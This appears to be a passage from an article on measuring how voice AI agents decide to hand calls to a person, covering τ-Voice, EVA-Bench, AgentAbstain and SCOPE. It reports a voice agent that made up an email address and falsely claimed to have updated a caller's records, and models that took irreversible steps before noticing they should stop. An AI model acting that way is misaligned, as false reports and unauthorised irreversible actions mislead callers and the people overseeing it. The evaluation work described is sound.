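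A correct transfer can also come too late. The number of turns before a transfer is most useful when the count starts at the first clear evidence of trouble. In the six-turn wings order, that evidence came at turn 3, so a transfer at turn 6 would be three turns late. The measure has to include callers who hung up while the agent was still trying. Otherwise, the average delay could fall because the callers who would have waited longest for a transfer gave up and weren't counted.

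All these figures can hide poor service to some groups of callers, such as people with strong regional accents or those on noisy lines. Suppose that 40 of the 200 calls that need a person come from people with strong regional accents, and that these calls account for 12 of B's 20 missed handoffs. B then misses 30% of their calls and 5% of everyone else's, although its overall rate is 10%. With only 40 calls, the true rate for this group could be anywhere from about 18% to 45%, so a company would have to collect extra calls from smaller groups to measure the difference well.

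### What τ-Voice counts as success

Ray and colleagues built τ-Voice from 278 customer service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. A simulated caller phones the agent with a goal, such as exchanging a product, and the agent has to follow a written policy and change the right records. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks as a text agent. The voice agents, released between December 2025 and February 2026, did much worse:

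| | Clean audio | Noise, accents and interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini Live | 31% | 26% |
| OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.5 | 49% | 35% |
| xAI's Grok voice agent | 51% | 38% |

Mishearing explains only part of the gap. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason at length before answering, completed 54%, barely more than the best voice agent did on clean audio. These scores are also out of date. Newer voice models such as Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime have scored far higher, but on an adapted version of the test, so it isn't safe to compare the scores directly.

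τ-Voice has no separate score for transfers. It compares the final database with the correct one and checks whether the agent told the caller what it had to. In the retail tasks, the policy permits a transfer only when a request falls outside what the agent can do. Failing to understand the caller isn't on its own a permitted reason.

In one published call, a customer wanted to exchange a jigsaw and correct her address, which required four changes to the records. The agent tried to look her up under an email address it had made up, and eventually found her account by name and postcode. It made only one of the four changes and falsely said it had updated the addresses on her orders. The test scored the call as a failure, but it would have given the same score if the agent had admitted the difficulty and handed off to a person. A test that scores an honest handoff the same as a false claim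 can't show which agent is safer. A training reward that gives no credit for a handoff has the same flaw.

In the failed calls that Ray and colleagues reviewed, agents most often had trouble identifying the caller. They got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter, and some stopped responding after repeated failures. Such calls are good candidates for a handoff, so a revised policy could allow a transfer after two failed attempts, and evaluators could record whether the agent made one.

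### Simulated callers who refuse a transfer

In *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a test from the software company ServiceNow, the agent's instructions allow it to hand off to a human. The test's 213 scenarios cover airline customers, healthcare staff and IT support. The airline agent is instructed to offer a transfer if the caller asks for one, if two attempts bring no progress, or if a valid claim exceeds its authority.

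The simulated caller has instructions about transfers as well. In some scenarios, the caller may accept one. The caller says yes, waits for the agent to confirm that the transfer is under way, says goodbye and hangs up. In others, the caller must refuse, even if the agent says it can't continue without transferring the call. The caller declines briefly and ends the call. (The airline prompt is inconsistent here: one passage tells the caller to hang up on the next turn, while another lets the agent try a different approach first.)

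Requiring the caller to refuse transfers stops an agent from avoiding a hard task by handing it off. But an agent that mishears a booking code twice and then offers a transfer, as its instructions require, will fail because the booking stays unchanged. That result is fair in a test of whether the agent can finish the task alone, but misleading in a test of handoffs, because the agent recognised that it was stuck and did what it should.

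EVA-Bench has no metric for the decision to transfer. A call passes on accuracy if the final database is correct, the agent stays faithful to its policy and the facts, and the agent pronounces details such as codes and amounts correctly. It passes on experience if the agent's timing, brevity and progress are good enough. None of the 12 systems had a pass rate above 50% on both measures. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 came closest, with 47% on accuracy and 57% on experience.

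Bogavelli and colleagues ran every scenario five times. The system with the highest accuracy score, a cascade built around GPT-5.4, passed 50% of calls on accuracy and 81% of scenarios at least once, but its estimated chance of passing a scenario five times in a row was only 22%. Repeated runs would be just as valuable for testing handoffs, because an agent that correctly hands off an emergency call in one test may well miss the same call in another.

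That cascade also went silent in 381 of 1,065 calls without added noise or accents. In 68% of those calls, the caller had just said fewer than five words, often a confirmation such as "Yes, that's correct". A caller who hears nothing gets neither an answer nor a person, so a handoff measure should count these calls as missed handoffs. The phone system could detect the silence with a timer.

Stalling can even make an agent look more careful. Another cascade broke policy in 48% of all its calls but 63% of the calls it finished, because an agent has less time to break a rule in a call that stops early. Early handoffs would have the same effect, so a company should compare agents' error rates on similar calls.

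The team repeated 90 of the scenarios with a French accent, coffee shop noise, or both. With both, cascades completed 19 percentage points fewer tasks on average, and one completed 31 points fewer. Speech language models lost no more than five points. The test used a different voice for the French accent, which could explain some of the difference. τ-Voice has a similar weakness, since its accented callers also have different personalities. Neither benchmark reports how often agents missed handoffs under these conditions, when callers are most likely to need one.

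### Paired tasks and automatic checks

One way to test the decision itself is to give the agent two nearly identical tasks that call for opposite choices. Latif and colleagues do this for text agents in AgentAbstain, which pairs each task with a slightly altered version that the agent should not carry out. An agent that always acts or never acts gets one version of every pair right, but never both.

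The best of 17 leading models handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. That would correspond to about 77% accuracy on each version if success on one didn't depend on success on the other. On average, the models were 21 percentage points more accurate when they should act than when they should hold back. Some took an irreversible step before detecting that they should have stopped. Models that were better at completing tasks weren't reliably better at abstaining, so task scores can't replace this test.

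The same design would suit a voice agent. In one recording, the caller could clearly say "fifteen wings", and in the other, noise from a passing lorry could obscure the end of the number. In another pair, the caller could ask about sesame in both calls, but the agent would have an allergen list in only one. To test handoffs, each pair would need one call the agent can finish and one that needs a person. Because the two calls are otherwise the same, the agent can't pass by transferring everyone who sounds angry or has an accent.

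Real calls don't come in pairs, so they need a different check. *SCOPE*, which compares whether a conversation warranted escalation with whether the agent escalated, breaks a written policy into narrow questions that small, cheap language models can answer. Ordinary code handles counting and combines the answers. For a restaurant, the questions might include:

- Did the caller ask for a person?
- Did the agent fail to understand this turn? (The code asks this about each turn and counts the failures.)
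- Did the agent's last reply start a transfer?

To find the program's mistakes, another model then writes conversations on which the program is likely to depart from the policy, and a stronger model labels them. A third step revises the questions or the code. The escalation task in *SCOPE* has 371 conversations and is difficult mainly because the evidence is spread over many turns. Splitting the decision into questions lets a reviewer see which answer led to a verdict. The verdicts also change less between runs than those of a large model that judges the whole conversation at once.

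A company that uses such a check should still count the two kinds of mismatch separately, for the reason agent A illustrates. Because the check works from text, it will also miss a misheard number that the caller didn't notice.

### Comparing the agent with a clinician

On medical calls, it is natural to compare the agent's handoff decision with a clinician's decision about the same patient. Medical studies report sensitivity, the share of patients needing a clinician whom the agent handed off, and specificity, the share of other patients whom it did not hand off. Sensitivity is 100% minus the missed handoff rate, and specificity is 100% minus the unneeded handoff rate. Agent B would have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 91.25%.

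The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of patients who needed help, which can be small even in a large study. Suppose an agent phones 200 people after eye surgery, 20 of whom need to be seen. If it escalates 18 of the 20, its sensitivity is 90%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. If it also gets 162 of the other 180 right, its specificity is 90%, with a much narrower range of about 85% to 94%. A total sample of 200 is therefore a poor guide to how precisely the study measures the agent's risk of missing serious cases. For the most dangerous symptoms, one miss could matter more than the average, as Hussein recognises in the proposal for critical failures.

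The clinician also needs better information than the agent had. If the agent never asks about pain, a doctor who only listens to the recording won't hear about it either, and the two will agree on the wrong decision. The clinician should speak to the patient separately and decide without knowing what the agent did.

### When experts disagree

Clinicians and call reviewers don't always agree on which calls needed a person, and even a low rate of labeling mistakes can distort the results. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 calls needed a person, and reviewers mislabel 5% of those calls and 5% of the other 800. They will label 230 calls as needing a person, 190 correctly and 40 incorrectly. An agent that transferred exactly the right 200 calls would then appear to miss 40 of the 230, or 17%.

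Two reviewers who each made mistakes at this rate would still agree on about 90% of calls. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, would be about 0.73. The linguists in Bogavelli and colleagues' study also reached about 0.73 when judging whether an agent had been faithful to its policy and the facts, but only 0.55 when judging whether a conversation had made acceptable progress. The second judgment is closer to deciding whether a conversation needed a person.

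On most measures, the automatic judges in EVA-Bench agreed with the linguists at least as well as the linguists agreed with each other. For the text measures, the linguists had read the verdicts of three candidate models before giving their own, which could have raised their agreement with the judges. The speech measure is better evidence because the linguists listened without seeing a verdict. The judge's agreement with them was 0.78, compared with 0.75 between the linguists.

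Reviewers can agree on a label after discussion even when the right answer is still unclear. Ray and colleagues' two reviewers initially agreed on 76 of 91 failed calls and resolved the rest through discussion. For handoffs, it would be more informative to publish the first-round disagreements and calculate the missed rate with and without the disputed calls. If the agent with the lower rate differs between the two calculations, the labels can't support a ranking. Where possible, the company should use an outcome, such as whether the right food arrived, instead of reviewers' opinions.

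### What simulated callers leave out

Simulated callers let researchers repeat the same call thousands of times, but they are unusually good at repairing misunderstandings. EVA-Bench tells its airline callers to correct a wrong amount immediately and to spell a misheard code in the alpha-bravo-charlie alphabet. Many real customers don't correct errors, and few of Emma's patients could have spelled their medication that way. The test therefore probably underestimates how many misunderstandings remain uncorrected at the end of a call.

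τ-Voice's callers can't mishear the agent, because the software gives them its words as text. A confirmation such as "Fifty wings, is that right?" reaches them perfectly, so the test can't reveal a readback that sounds like "fifteen" on a bad line. Ray and colleagues also say that their simulated callers are more patient than real ones. An agent that makes six attempts before transferring might do well with them and lose most real callers by the third.

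Simulated callers also make mistakes. They caused the first critical error in 14 of the 91 failed τ-Voice calls that the team reviewed. Bogavelli and colleagues had to rerun 12% of the trials they examined because of caller errors. The most common error, ending the call too soon, appeared in 64% of the trials that their behaviour check flagged. Removing these calls is sensible when comparing agents on a fixed task. But real callers do hang up early, so a test of handoffs has to include callers who run out of patience before the agent offers to transfer them to a person.

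EVA-Bench's callers also hang up as soon as the agent says it is connecting them, so a transfer to an unanswered phone looks the same as one that works. A company can check whether anyone answers by calling its own line, as Senator Warren's office did with Social Security's, and waiting.
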